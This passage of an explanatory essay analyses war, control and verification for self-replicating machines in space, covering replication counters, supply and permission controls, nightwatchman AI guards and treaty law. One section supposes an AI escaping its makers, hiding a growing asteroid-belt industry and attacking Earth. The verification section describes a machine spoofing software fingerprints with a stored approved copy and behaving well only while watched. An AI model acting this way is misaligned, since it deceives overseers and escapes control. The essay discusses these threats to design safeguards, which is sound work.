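wide, where λ is the wavelength and d the width of the mirror that sends the beam. Over the same 300 million kilometres, infrared light from a ten-metre mirror makes a spot about 30 kilometres wide. A beam of one terawatt, more than a quarter of the world's average electricity use, would then warm the target about as much as sunlight warms the Earth. A mirror one kilometre wide would shrink the spot to 300 metres and make it 10,000 times as intense, enough to melt metal. So a victim would probably see the weapon under construction, even if it never saw the shot coming.

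The delay also makes moving targets hard to hit. The attacker sees a ship where it was 17 minutes ago, and the beam needs another 17 minutes to get there. In those 34 minutes, a ship accelerating at only a thousandth of Earth's gravity can move 20 kilometres from its expected position. A planet or a mine on an asteroid can't dodge, so an enemy can aim at it years ahead.

Striking first makes sense only if it stops the victim from hitting back. *Colder Wars* argues that pre-emptive strikes in space are almost certain, because attacks could come from any direction, do enormous damage, overcome any defence and arrive unseen. But most of its examples involve enemies at other stars. Within the solar system, a victim with 115 days' notice could launch all its weapons before the first projectile lands. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Why a Mars colony would lead to a first strike situation*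 concludes that striking first would bring no advantage with current kinds of weapon, because the defenders would see a fleet approaching.

The Cold War suggests the fear of retaliation can keep enemies from attacking each other, at least for some decades. Perkovich thinks Deudney underrates this deterrent, and Bleddyn Bowen, another reviewer of the book, writes that mutually assured destruction would extend to a settled solar system.

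Retaliation requires knowing who attacked. The fallout from a nuclear bomb reveals which country made it, but *Colder Wars* points out that an asteroid from the victim's own neighbourhood would not identify the attacker. One power could steal an asteroid from a second and throw it at a third. With only a few powers in the solar system and telescopes tracking most large objects, investigators would have a better chance of finding the attacker than the victims in Torres's scenario, who would have to search among billions of species. Any power not yet under attack might also punish the aggressor, for fear of being next.

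### Who is more exposed

Nearly everyone alive lives on Earth, and an enemy can calculate where it will be for centuries ahead. Earth's gravity also helps an attacker. Anything that falls from far away arrives at 11 kilometres a second or more, with at least the energy of about 15 times its weight in TNT, while anything the defenders launch in reply must first escape that gravity.

However, Earth's atmosphere destroys small projectiles, and Earth has far more industry than any young colony. Its defenders can shelter underground, build much larger lasers than a ship can carry, and cool them with seawater. Earth would therefore be hard to invade but fairly easy to damage.

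Ćirković thinks defenders would have an overwhelming advantage in a war between stars. The invaders would be years from their supplies, and the defenders could wreck whatever the invaders had come to steal. Supply lines within the solar system are much shorter, though, and an enemy that only wanted to destroy Earth wouldn't have to invade it.

A scattered population of machines would be much harder to eliminate. If Earth destroyed 99.99 per cent of a million small stations in the asteroid belt, a hundred would remain. If those doubled in number every year, there would be a million again in less than 14 years. Backups would also make the threat of destruction less effective against an AI that cared only about its goals. To deter it, Earth would have to threaten something those goals required, such as access to sunlight.

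The machines would be more vulnerable if they all depended on one chip factory. If that factory were on Earth, they would harm themselves by attacking Earth.

Hacking could take fewer resources than any of these weapons, and distance gives very little protection against it. Malicious software travels at the speed of light, gives off no heat on the way, and can capture a factory without damaging it. Ćirković suggests that aggressive ideologies would spread more easily as self-reproducing software than by fleets. If the colonies all ran copies of one program, an attack that worked on one might work on all the others within hours.

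### Why rivals fight when a deal would cost less

Even the winner of a war usually loses something, so some division of the spoils is nearly always better for both sides than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why the two sides so often fail to agree on one.

Suppose that A and B dispute a group of asteroids worth 100. A would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any agreement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and a and b are the two sides' costs as shares of the prize, a peaceful share x must satisfy

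p − a < x < p + b.

The range of possible deals is as wide as the two costs added together.

Hidden information can eliminate that range. If A believes it would win 90 per cent of the time, it will demand at least 80, but if B believes that A would win only half the time, it will offer at most 60. They can't resolve this disagreement simply by talking, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

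Radio delay hardly affects negotiations. Even negotiators on Earth and at Neptune could exchange nearly three rounds of offers a day. It is much harder to verify how much industry the other side has. If that industry doubles every year and an inspector takes two years to get there, it will have quadrupled by the time the inspector arrives.

Minds that can be copied make it even harder to judge an enemy's strength. A power with enough spare computers could turn one trained pilot into a million in a day, so a rival would have to count chips and ships instead of soldiers. But copying could also expose a bluff, because anyone who stole a copy of the enemy's negotiator could run it through thousands of simulated talks to find the lowest offer it would accept.

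A second obstacle is that one side may be unable to trust the other's promises, and growth makes this worse. Suppose Earth and a colony can divide 100 units now and, because industry is growing, 1,000 units later. Each side would lose 100 units in a war, and the winner would take everything from then on. Earth has an 80 per cent chance of winning now, but only 20 per cent later.

If Earth attacks now, it can expect 780, which is 80 per cent of 1,100, less 100. If it waits, it can get at most 400, made up of the 100 available now and 300 later. The colony would concede no more than that 300 because by then it could expect 700 from fighting. The colony would gladly promise Earth 800 in total, since it expects only 120 from a war now. But it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong, so Earth attacks even though both would have preferred the deal.

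If Earth were tempted to attack a colony before it caught up militarily, the time available would depend on how fast the colony grew. A colony that started with 1 per cent of Earth's military industry and doubled it every year would catch up in about seven years if Earth's grew by 3 per cent a year. Earth could get a fleet to Mars in that time but not to Neptune, if the trip took as long as Voyager 2's. If the colony's industry doubled every month, it would catch up in about seven months, roughly the length of a flight to Mars. Earth would then have to attack while the colony was still tiny, with very little evidence that it was hostile. A colony that understood this would have strong reason to hide its growth or spread out.

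An advantage in striking first creates a similar problem of trust. Suppose A wins 60 per cent of the time if it strikes first and 55 per cent if B does. The gap of 5 points is smaller than the 20 points the two sides would together lose by fighting, so they could still make a deal. If the figures are 85 and 35, the gap of 50 is larger than those losses, and at least one side would gain by attacking under any division. Landry's argument depends on a gap this large. Slow projectiles that a victim can see coming keep the gap small, while hacking and very powerful lasers would widen it.

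Copyable minds also reduce the losses from war, since a side that loses a million pilots can restore them from a file. This narrows the range of deals both sides would prefer to fighting. If each side lost 1 instead of 10 by fighting, A's share would have to fall between 59 and 61, and a small misjudgement could start a war. A colony with human inhabitants would have more to lose and so more reason to settle. An archived mind might help with trust, since it could honour a treaty for longer than any human government lasts, provided its owners didn't replace it.

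### Machines that prey on machines

War is a decision in these examples. Forgan models a simpler kind of conflict in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019), in which some probes mutate and begin to dismantle others for parts. He wanted to know whether this could explain why nobody has seen an alien probe.

He placed 500 stars in the part of the galaxy best suited to life and linked them into a network of neighbours. Each star has a population of ordinary probes, the prey, and a population of predators. He used the Lotka–Volterra equations, which biologists apply to foxes and rabbits. In words, they amount to this:

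- The prey multiply in proportion to their number, more slowly as they approach the most that the star can support. They lose members at a rate proportional to the number of prey times the number of predators.
- The predators multiply in proportion to that same product, and die off at a steady rate.
- Both populations also gain probes from neighbouring stars and lose probes to them.

With one star and no limit on the prey, the two populations rise and fall every 8.6 million years. The predators eat most of the prey and then starve, and the prey recover. If the star can support only 20,000 prey probes, the swings die away and the prey settle at about 1,000. Across the whole network of stars, the populations either settle or keep fluctuating, depending on how much conditions vary between stars. When very few probes travel, settling takes 200 to 400 million years. Forgan found that plenty of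 prey survived in every case, so predators could not explain why we see no alien probes.

Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) object in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* that a mutant probe would still be able to mine. Forgan's predators starve without prey, but predators that can also mine keep multiplying. In Chen, Ni and Ong's model, the original probes die out and the predators spread in their place, about as fast as the originals would have. Further mutations could produce new predators, so the same thing might happen repeatedly.

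Another argument that the prey would survive depends on unlimited room. Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) compares the original probes to a disc spreading outwards. Predators appear later and travel no faster, so their disc stays smaller and never reaches the leading edge. In the solar system, the probes at the leading edge would run out of planets within decades, and the predators would catch up.

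The equations have no built-in timescale. If Forgan's rates applied per year instead of per million years, the prey would double in a little over a year and the populations would rise and fall every 8.6 years. A predator in the solar system might also have more reason to attack than one among the stars, at least while chips were scarce, because stealing a neighbour's chips would be much easier than building a chip plant.

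But the model leaves out nearly everything that would matter in a war. Its probes can't negotiate, hide, form alliances or call for help, and their owners never intervene. Owners on Earth could learn of the first attack within hours and warn every other site the same day. Random mutation is also unlikely to produce predators, because machines can easily check their copies for errors. A predator in the solar system would more likely have been designed as one, or have learned to raid because raiding worked.

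### An AI that escapes into space

War between machines and Earth could come about most directly if an AI escaped its makers, built an industry where nobody could easily reach it, and returned with more weapons than Earth could stop. The AI might not need a rocket, because it could send itself by radio in minutes to a colony that already had suitable computers. According to Fenwick, Deudney thinks settling space would increase the danger from AI, since Earth could not prevent a distant colony from developing a hostile one.

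Suppose the AI controls a 100-tonne factory in the asteroid belt that doubles every year. After 20 years it has 105 million tonnes of machinery, enough to turn out million-tonne projectiles. In the 25th year it adds 1.7 billion tonnes, nearly as much as the world's steelworks make in a year. The AI doesn't have to be cleverer than everyone on Earth for this to work, but several other things have to be true:

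- The factory can make all its own parts, including the chips that the AI runs on.
- Nobody notices it, or nobody acts, for about 20 years.
- Earth doesn't build a similar industry of its own.
- Weapons beat defences when both sides have plenty of material.
- The AI wants something that it can get only by attacking Earth.

Staying hidden would be difficult. If the factory used the same solar roof as NASA's lunar design, enlarged for the weaker sunlight in the belt, it would be about 11 kilometres across after ten years. Astronomers have catalogued nearly all the asteroids of that size, so a new object would attract attention. The AI could spread its machines over many asteroids or use nuclear reactors, but the machines would still give off heat.

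Early detection would make it much cheaper for Earth to catch up. At $1,000 per kilogram delivered, Earth could match the AI's industry in its tenth year by sending 100,000 tonnes of equipment, for about $100 billion in freight. Ten years later, the freight would cost about a thousand times as much. Early detection would also let Earth attack while the factory was still in one place.

If the machines doubled every month, the AI would go from 100 tonnes of machines to 105 million tonnes in 20 months, and Earth's first ship might not arrive until most of that time had passed.

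## What could keep such machines in check?

Ships sent from Earth after a colony turns hostile may arrive too late. Most proposals for controlling self-replicating machines therefore take effect earlier, through the design of the first machine or something that travels with it.

### A counter that runs out

Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes a limit on replication modelled on one in human cells. Our chromosomes end in DNA called telomeres, which hold no instructions. A cell can't copy the end of the strand, so its telomeres get shorter each time it divides. After about 50 divisions, they are too short for the cell to divide again.

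Ellery's machine would store its description in magnetic core memory, which the Apollo spacecraft's computers also used and in which each tiny magnetic ring holds one bit. Designers add a tail of blank rings, one for each allowed cycle of copying. To reproduce, a machine must first remove a ring from its own tail. It then builds copies with tails of the same shortened length and writes the description into them, so after the allowed number of cycles the machines have no blank rings left to remove and can't reproduce.

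Suppose the first machine has a tail of ten rings, and every machine builds two copies in each cycle. Each machine becomes three, so after i cycles the population is

P = (1 + 2)^i.

| Cycles completed | Machines | Rings left on each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 243 | 5 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0 |

At 100 tonnes each, the machines would weigh 5.9 million tonnes when copying stopped. (For a cap of 24 cycles Ellery gives 424 billion machines, but the formula gives 282 billion. The larger figure seems to come from adding up the totals for all 24 cycles, which counts the older machines again each time.)

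The parent machine has to shorten its own tail as well as those of its copies. A cell stops existing as a separate parent when it divides, but a factory keeps running after it has built another. If it shortened only its copies' tails, the first machine could keep building forever, and after 20 cycles there would be 320 million machines.

Ellery worries most about machines that build two copies per cycle, because each needs a second counter, such as a switch, to register that it has finished both. If the switch sticks, the machine keeps building without removing another ring, much as a cancer cell keeps dividing because it can rebuild its telomeres. Suppose the fault has a one-in-a-million chance of arising in each new machine, and copies inherit it. The chance that it arises in at least one of the 59,048 copies is about 6 per cent, and one such machine is enough to start a line that never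 stops replicating.

A machine that builds one copy per cycle doesn't need the switch. It would take 16 cycles instead of 10 to reach about the same population, but that seems a reasonable trade for removing the part most likely to cause a runaway.

As a last resort, Ellery would store a computer virus in each machine, and an attempt to build a third copy would set it off. The virus would rewrite the machine's neural networks so that they only output their own connection strengths. Setting every connection to zero would be simpler, but hair-thin whiskers of metal can grow across the gaps in a circuit and might reconnect it.

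The cap would prevent accidental runaway growth, and ten cycles leave little time for natural selection. But the cap doesn't control the machines' goals, so 59,049 machines could still disobey or fight each other. An intelligent machine that wanted more descendants could also make and fit more rings. The cap therefore suits the simple machines Ellery has in mind, with their printed circuits, better than a colony run by advanced AI.

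Ellery told Universe Today, in *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, that he isn't convinced runaway copying is realistic, because machines can spread only as far as their resources allow. Freitas and Merkle expect a replicator to wear out or suffer damage after a finite number of copies, but this doesn't cap the population. If every machine makes two copies before breaking down, the population still doubles each generation.

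### Withholding the salt

Copying can also depend on a supply that people can withhold. Ellery and Eiben chose table salt for their lunar machines, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. Without salt from Earth, the machines couldn't make magnets for their motors, transparent glass or silicone, and couldn't replenish the chemical bath in which they refine metals. A depot near the Moon's south pole would control the supply of tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium from meteorites, which the machines would need for tool steel, magnets and vacuum tubes.

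Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that withholding salt wouldn't work on Mars, and that the depots would become bottlenecks as the machines multiplied. Stopping the supply also leaves existing machines running. Ellery adds in a later paper that such controls are no use for an interstellar probe, which has to use whatever materials it finds.

More frequent deliveries give tighter control, because a colony needs enough stock to last until the next one. A colony on the Moon that doubles every year and receives monthly deliveries needs stock for only 6 per cent growth. On Mars, with a delivery every 26 months, it needs enough to grow 4.5-fold. At Neptune, enough stock to last through a single twelve-year flight would let it grow about 4,000-fold. The owners could avoid sending so much at once by keeping a line of small cargo ships on the way. If the colony misbehaved, they could order the ships to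 fly past, and the order would arrive within hours.

Earth could also send permission instead of material. Before building each copy, a machine would need a new code signed with Earth's secret key. Each code would expire after a month, so nobody could stockpile them, and radio would deliver them anywhere in the solar system the same day. But a machine that could leave out its signature check could leave out this check too, whereas it can't easily do without magnets.

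### A guard on every probe

Limits on copying don't stop a colony from attacking its neighbours with the machines it already has. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. To enforce property rights in space, a supplement to the scenario suggests that "all probes sent to colonize other star systems carry a nightwatchman ASI", an artificial superintelligence that would stop the colony from sending out probes to seize what belongs to others.

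Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops that passage into a proposal to put a guard at every settled star to prevent attacks. News of an attack on one galaxy might take millions of years to reach the next, far too late for anyone to punish the attacker. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's nightwatchman state, which does nothing except enforce contracts, protect property and defend its people.

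The guard would arrive with the first probe and stay stronger than anything else in the colony by monitoring heavy industry and the creation of any new superintelligence. It would let the inhabitants govern themselves, but would stop them from taking other people's property, causing suffering on an astronomical scale, or doing anything that might destroy the universe. Some physicists think an experiment could in principle set off a bubble of destruction that expands at the speed of light. No ship capable of founding a rival colony could leave without a copy of the guard. Very slow ships, or ships that couldn't reproduce, would not need one.

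If the guard worked, it would prevent wars between colonies even if the colonists' goals had drifted, because it would not rely on their good intentions. Forethought itself raises three serious objections.

The first concern is lock-in, because a code that is too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress for ever. One that is too narrow or too easy to change would leave room for abuse. Forethought would settle the code only after long reflection, and suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once settlers had reached every star they could. Its separate essay *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global institutions explicitly temporary, which might also suit the guards' code.

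The guards could also end up protecting an unfair division of property, which would be very hard to undo if they were perfectly reliable. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a post on LessWrong, objects that in the scenario the rich buy up other people's galaxies, so the wealth people happened to have before advanced AI permanently shapes who owns the universe. It suggests giving everyone a share that they can't sell.

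The second objection is that identical guards would share any flaw, and each would be the strongest power in its colony. Using several designs would make it less likely that all the guards fail together, but more likely that at least one design is flawed. If each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, a single design used everywhere has a 1 per cent chance of failing in every colony. With ten designs, the chance that all are flawed is negligible, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to nearly 10 per cent. One design is therefore safer if a single rogue colony could destroy the universe.

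Forethought's third objection is that the guard might have to watch every large factory in a star system. Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with that power. It calls this a crux and would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the guard would enforce only the narrow code.

Those guarantees assume somebody has already learned to build a superintelligence with reliable goals. Anyone who could do that could presumably also build a trustworthy mine manager, and then the machines' own goals would be much less of a worry. The guard would still be useful against owners who deliberately chose an aggressive manager.

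### Guards within reach of Earth

Forethought designed its guard for probes that leave the solar system. Its argument is weaker within the solar system, as one of its footnotes suggests by citing Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia. Radio delays between the planets are far shorter.

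Earth has no force at the site. Torres argued that a common government in space would respond too late, and a local guard would meet that objection. The guard could be much more modest than Forethought's. It might be a separate computer system, from a different maker, that could cut the power to the refineries, block launches and ask Earth what to do. It would be without instructions only until Earth answered, but it would have to be strong enough to hold the site until help arrived, which could take years. A simple guard would probably lose if the mine ran on a superintelligence.

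Shorter delays also ease two of Forethought's objections. People on Earth could correct a bad code the same day, so nobody would have to settle it permanently. They could also repair a shared flaw by sending an update, as long as the guards still accepted updates. Using several designs makes more sense in the solar system than among the stars. If one guard in ten failed, the rogue colony would face Earth and nine guarded neighbours, and it presumably couldn't destroy the universe before they reacted.

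Ownership is a harder problem. Neither an American nor a Chinese company would want the other country's superintelligence to have power over its mine. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes that the two countries share one as the centrepiece of an AI treaty. If they had already agreed on a guard for Earth, they could send copies with the first colonies. Agreeing on one after the colonies had become valuable would be much harder.

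A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggests using the solar system as a trial. People would get about ten times more resources at each step, rather than a share of the universe at once, and everyone would see what went wrong before the next step. Ellery's counter could put this into practice. A tail of two rings allows ninefold growth, after which the colony would have to wait for Earth to inspect it and send more rings.

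### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

More than 110 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article VI makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space and requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of their activities. Article II bars countries from appropriating any part of space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means.

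The treaty doesn't define continuing supervision. TalksOnLaw's *Outer Space*, course material based on an interview with the law professor Frans von der Dunk, explains that treaties set the main rules and governments apply them through national regulation. Supervision can't require constant steering, since satellites already run themselves for hours between contacts. For a self-replicating mine, a licence could cap the number of machines, name the sites they may use, and require regular reports and a working stop command. A colony that doubles every year grows by 1.3 per cent a week, so even weekly reports would keep a regulator well informed.

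The number of machines is a bigger obstacle to human oversight than the radio delay. If one official can oversee 100 machines, a mine that starts with one machine and doubles every year needs about ten officials after ten years and about 10,500 after twenty. Regulators would have to use AI to supervise the machines, and they would need some reason to trust their AI more than the company's.

Copies also raise a question of liability that the treaty's drafters had no reason to consider. Under the treaty, a country that launches an object, or has it launched, is liable for the damage that object does, but nobody launches a machine that another machine builds on Ceres. Lawyers could argue that the copy is a product of the launched machine, or that it is a new object with no launching state. A licence could settle the question by making the government that approved the first machine responsible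 for every later copy.

A country has been held to account before for a machine it had lost control of. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, malfunctioned and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The Soviet Union later paid three million Canadian dollars. A government facing that kind of liability for a million machines would have good reason to demand strict limits before launch. One could even read Article VI as forbidding a government to license a machine it knows it won't be able to supervise.

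Article II has less practical effect on machines that spread. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* describes a dispute over whether the ban covers companies as well as governments, and whether people can own material they dig up. American law has allowed companies to own what they mine in space since 2015. If a company's machines turned half of an asteroid into more machines, the company would own the machines but not the asteroid, though this distinction would matter less each year as the machines used up the rest.

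The ban also conflicts with the nightwatchman proposal. A guard can enforce property rights over whole star systems only if somebody holds those rights, and under Article II no country can claim them. The countries involved would have to replace the treaty or agree on a new kind of right to use territory.

Enforcement is also weak. The Federation of American Scientists' *One Small Step* (2023) asks what legal system a country could use if another violated its territorial rights in space, and what would keep the dispute from turning military. It concludes, "Right now, the answer is none." That slightly overstates the problem, since a 1972 convention provides for a commission to hear claims for damage, but the commission's decision is binding only if both sides have agreed to that. Any country can also leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice.

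Governments are working on related rules. In August 2025 an American executive order required the Commerce Department to propose a way of authorising new kinds of space activity that Article VI covers but existing regulations don't clearly address. According to O'Brien, a United Nations working group has until 2027 to study the law on space resources and whether further international agreements are needed. O'Brien has drafted a model agreement that would give companies property rights in exchange for public obligations, which could include a limit on copying.

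The law article *Interplanetary risk regulation* argues that risks between planets call for new institutions beyond the existing treaties. Kovic (2021) complained that there had been almost no progress on governing space colonisation, and thought people had a duty to make it as safe as possible.

All these rules work through people on Earth, who have offices, bank accounts and licences to lose. The rules could prevent a careless launch or a race in which companies cut corners. But machines that had already escaped human control would not be party to any agreement or have assets on Earth for a court to seize.

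### Not building them

Sagan and Newman argued in 1983 that a wise civilisation would not need such rules, because it would never build the machines. They thought Tipler had underestimated how fast his probes would multiply and that, left alone, the probes would eventually consume much of the galaxy. Prudent civilisations would therefore also destroy any they found. Others had already raised similar doubts in letters to the magazine Physics Today, which Science Frontiers summarised in 1982. One writer remarked that humans were already such a machine, since they reproduce, use a lot of energy, like to explore and have overrun the Earth.

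The usual objection to voluntary restraint is that it fails if even one actor refuses. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* says the galaxy could fill with probes if a single civilisation decided to send them. Even if 20 governments and companies each had an independent 95 per cent chance of holding back for a century, the chance that all of them would do so is only 36 per cent. Ellery thinks giving up the technology is unrealistic because it would be so profitable.

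This reply is more convincing for the galaxy than for the solar system. Civilisations at different stars can't coordinate and may not even know about each other, so one that builds the machines anyway could have a million years' head start. In the solar system, everyone who might build one still lives on the same planet, buys parts from the same few suppliers and launches from sites that satellites watch. The others could stop a project early or threaten to build their own in response. Nuclear weapons are a partly encouraging comparison. Nine countries have them, although several times that number could probably have built them.

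Postponing is easier to defend than abstaining for ever. Peppiatt, in *The Case Against The Stars*, a 2026 book on the suffering that space colonisation could cause, argues that nobody should take an action now if it meets four conditions:

- it is effectively irreversible;
- it carries a real risk of catastrophe, even if nobody can say how large the risk is;
- nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions;
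- waiting would not sacrifice comparable benefits.

Peppiatt thinks that founding self-sufficient, autonomous colonies and creating vast populations of digital minds both meet all four criteria. The catastrophes in the book include war, permanent tyranny, factory farming on a huge scale and the suffering of artificial minds.

The first condition doesn't rule out industry in space. A mine that needs chips from Earth is reversible, at least gradually, because its machines will wear out if the deliveries stop. The argument starts to apply at about the point where a colony can make everything it needs.

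The fourth condition is the most doubtful. Humanity as a whole would lose very little by waiting. The Sun will last roughly another five billion years, and a century is about one fifty-millionth of that time. People who want a second home in case of disaster on Earth would consider the delay more serious. But a country that waits while its rival doesn't could lose most of the solar system. Each country could therefore have reason to start even if all of them agreed that a delay would be best for everyone. They would be much more willing to wait if they could check that the others were waiting too.

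### What could be checked from Earth

A self-replicating machine is easiest to inspect before launch. Early-warning satellites can detect every large rocket launch but not what the rocket carries. Inspectors at the launch site could count the printers and furnaces, look for chip-making equipment, and test the generation counter.

| What people want to know | How they could check | Main difficulty |
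|---|---|---|
| What the first machine can make | Inspect it before launch | The owner could send extra equipment later |
| How fast the colony is growing | Photograph it from orbit around the site | Machines can work underground |
| How much power it uses | Measure its heat with a telescope | Sunlit rock gives off heat too |
| Whether the generation counters work | Examine machines on site | Travel takes months or years |
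| What software it runs | Ask for a fingerprint of the memory | The machine can keep an approved file just to answer with |
| What it is trying to achieve | No reliable method yet | It may behave well only while somebody is watching |

Heat may not reveal a factory on an asteroid. Most asteroids are dark and already turn nearly all the sunlight that hits them into heat. A factory that covers part of the surface with solar panels uses the same sunlight and eventually gives off about the same heat, so the asteroid looks much the same from far away. The total heat rises only when the panels extend past the asteroid's edge or the factory switches on a reactor. If the factory doubled every year and needed as much panel area for its mass as NASA's lunar design, adjusted for the weaker sunlight, its heat would not reveal it for about three years on an asteroid one kilometre wide and nearly ten on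 one ten kilometres wide. Its colour might reveal it sooner, but only to an astronomer who examined that asteroid.

The same difficulty weakens Tipler's argument from the absence of alien probes, because astronomers have examined very few small asteroids closely enough to notice a factory. Ellery also makes this argument, according to Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Galaxy* (2022).

Software is harder still to check. Earth could send a machine a random number and ask for a fingerprint calculated from that number and the contents of the machine's memory. The machine couldn't prepare the answer beforehand, but it could run a different program and calculate the right answer from a stored copy of the approved one. Inspectors could rule this out on a computer built on Earth by filling all of its known memory, leaving no room for the stored copy, but a colony that makes its own memory can have more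 than it reports.

Robots or cameras at every site would help, provided the colony didn't control them. The treaty already gives its members a reciprocal right to visit each other's stations on the Moon and other bodies, with advance notice. Mahns (2025), in *Advancing Space Governance*, proposes an international space monitoring system, though mainly to deal with crowded orbits, competition for resources and sustainability. Extending a similar system to the asteroid belt would take far more spacecraft.

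Even inspectors on site couldn't examine every machine, and they would have to open about 56,000 of Ellery's 59,049 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a single faulty counter. It would be easier to watch for new machines after the tenth cycle, when every working counter has run out. Images from an orbiting camera could then reveal a runaway from a single factory under construction, without anyone having to read its software.
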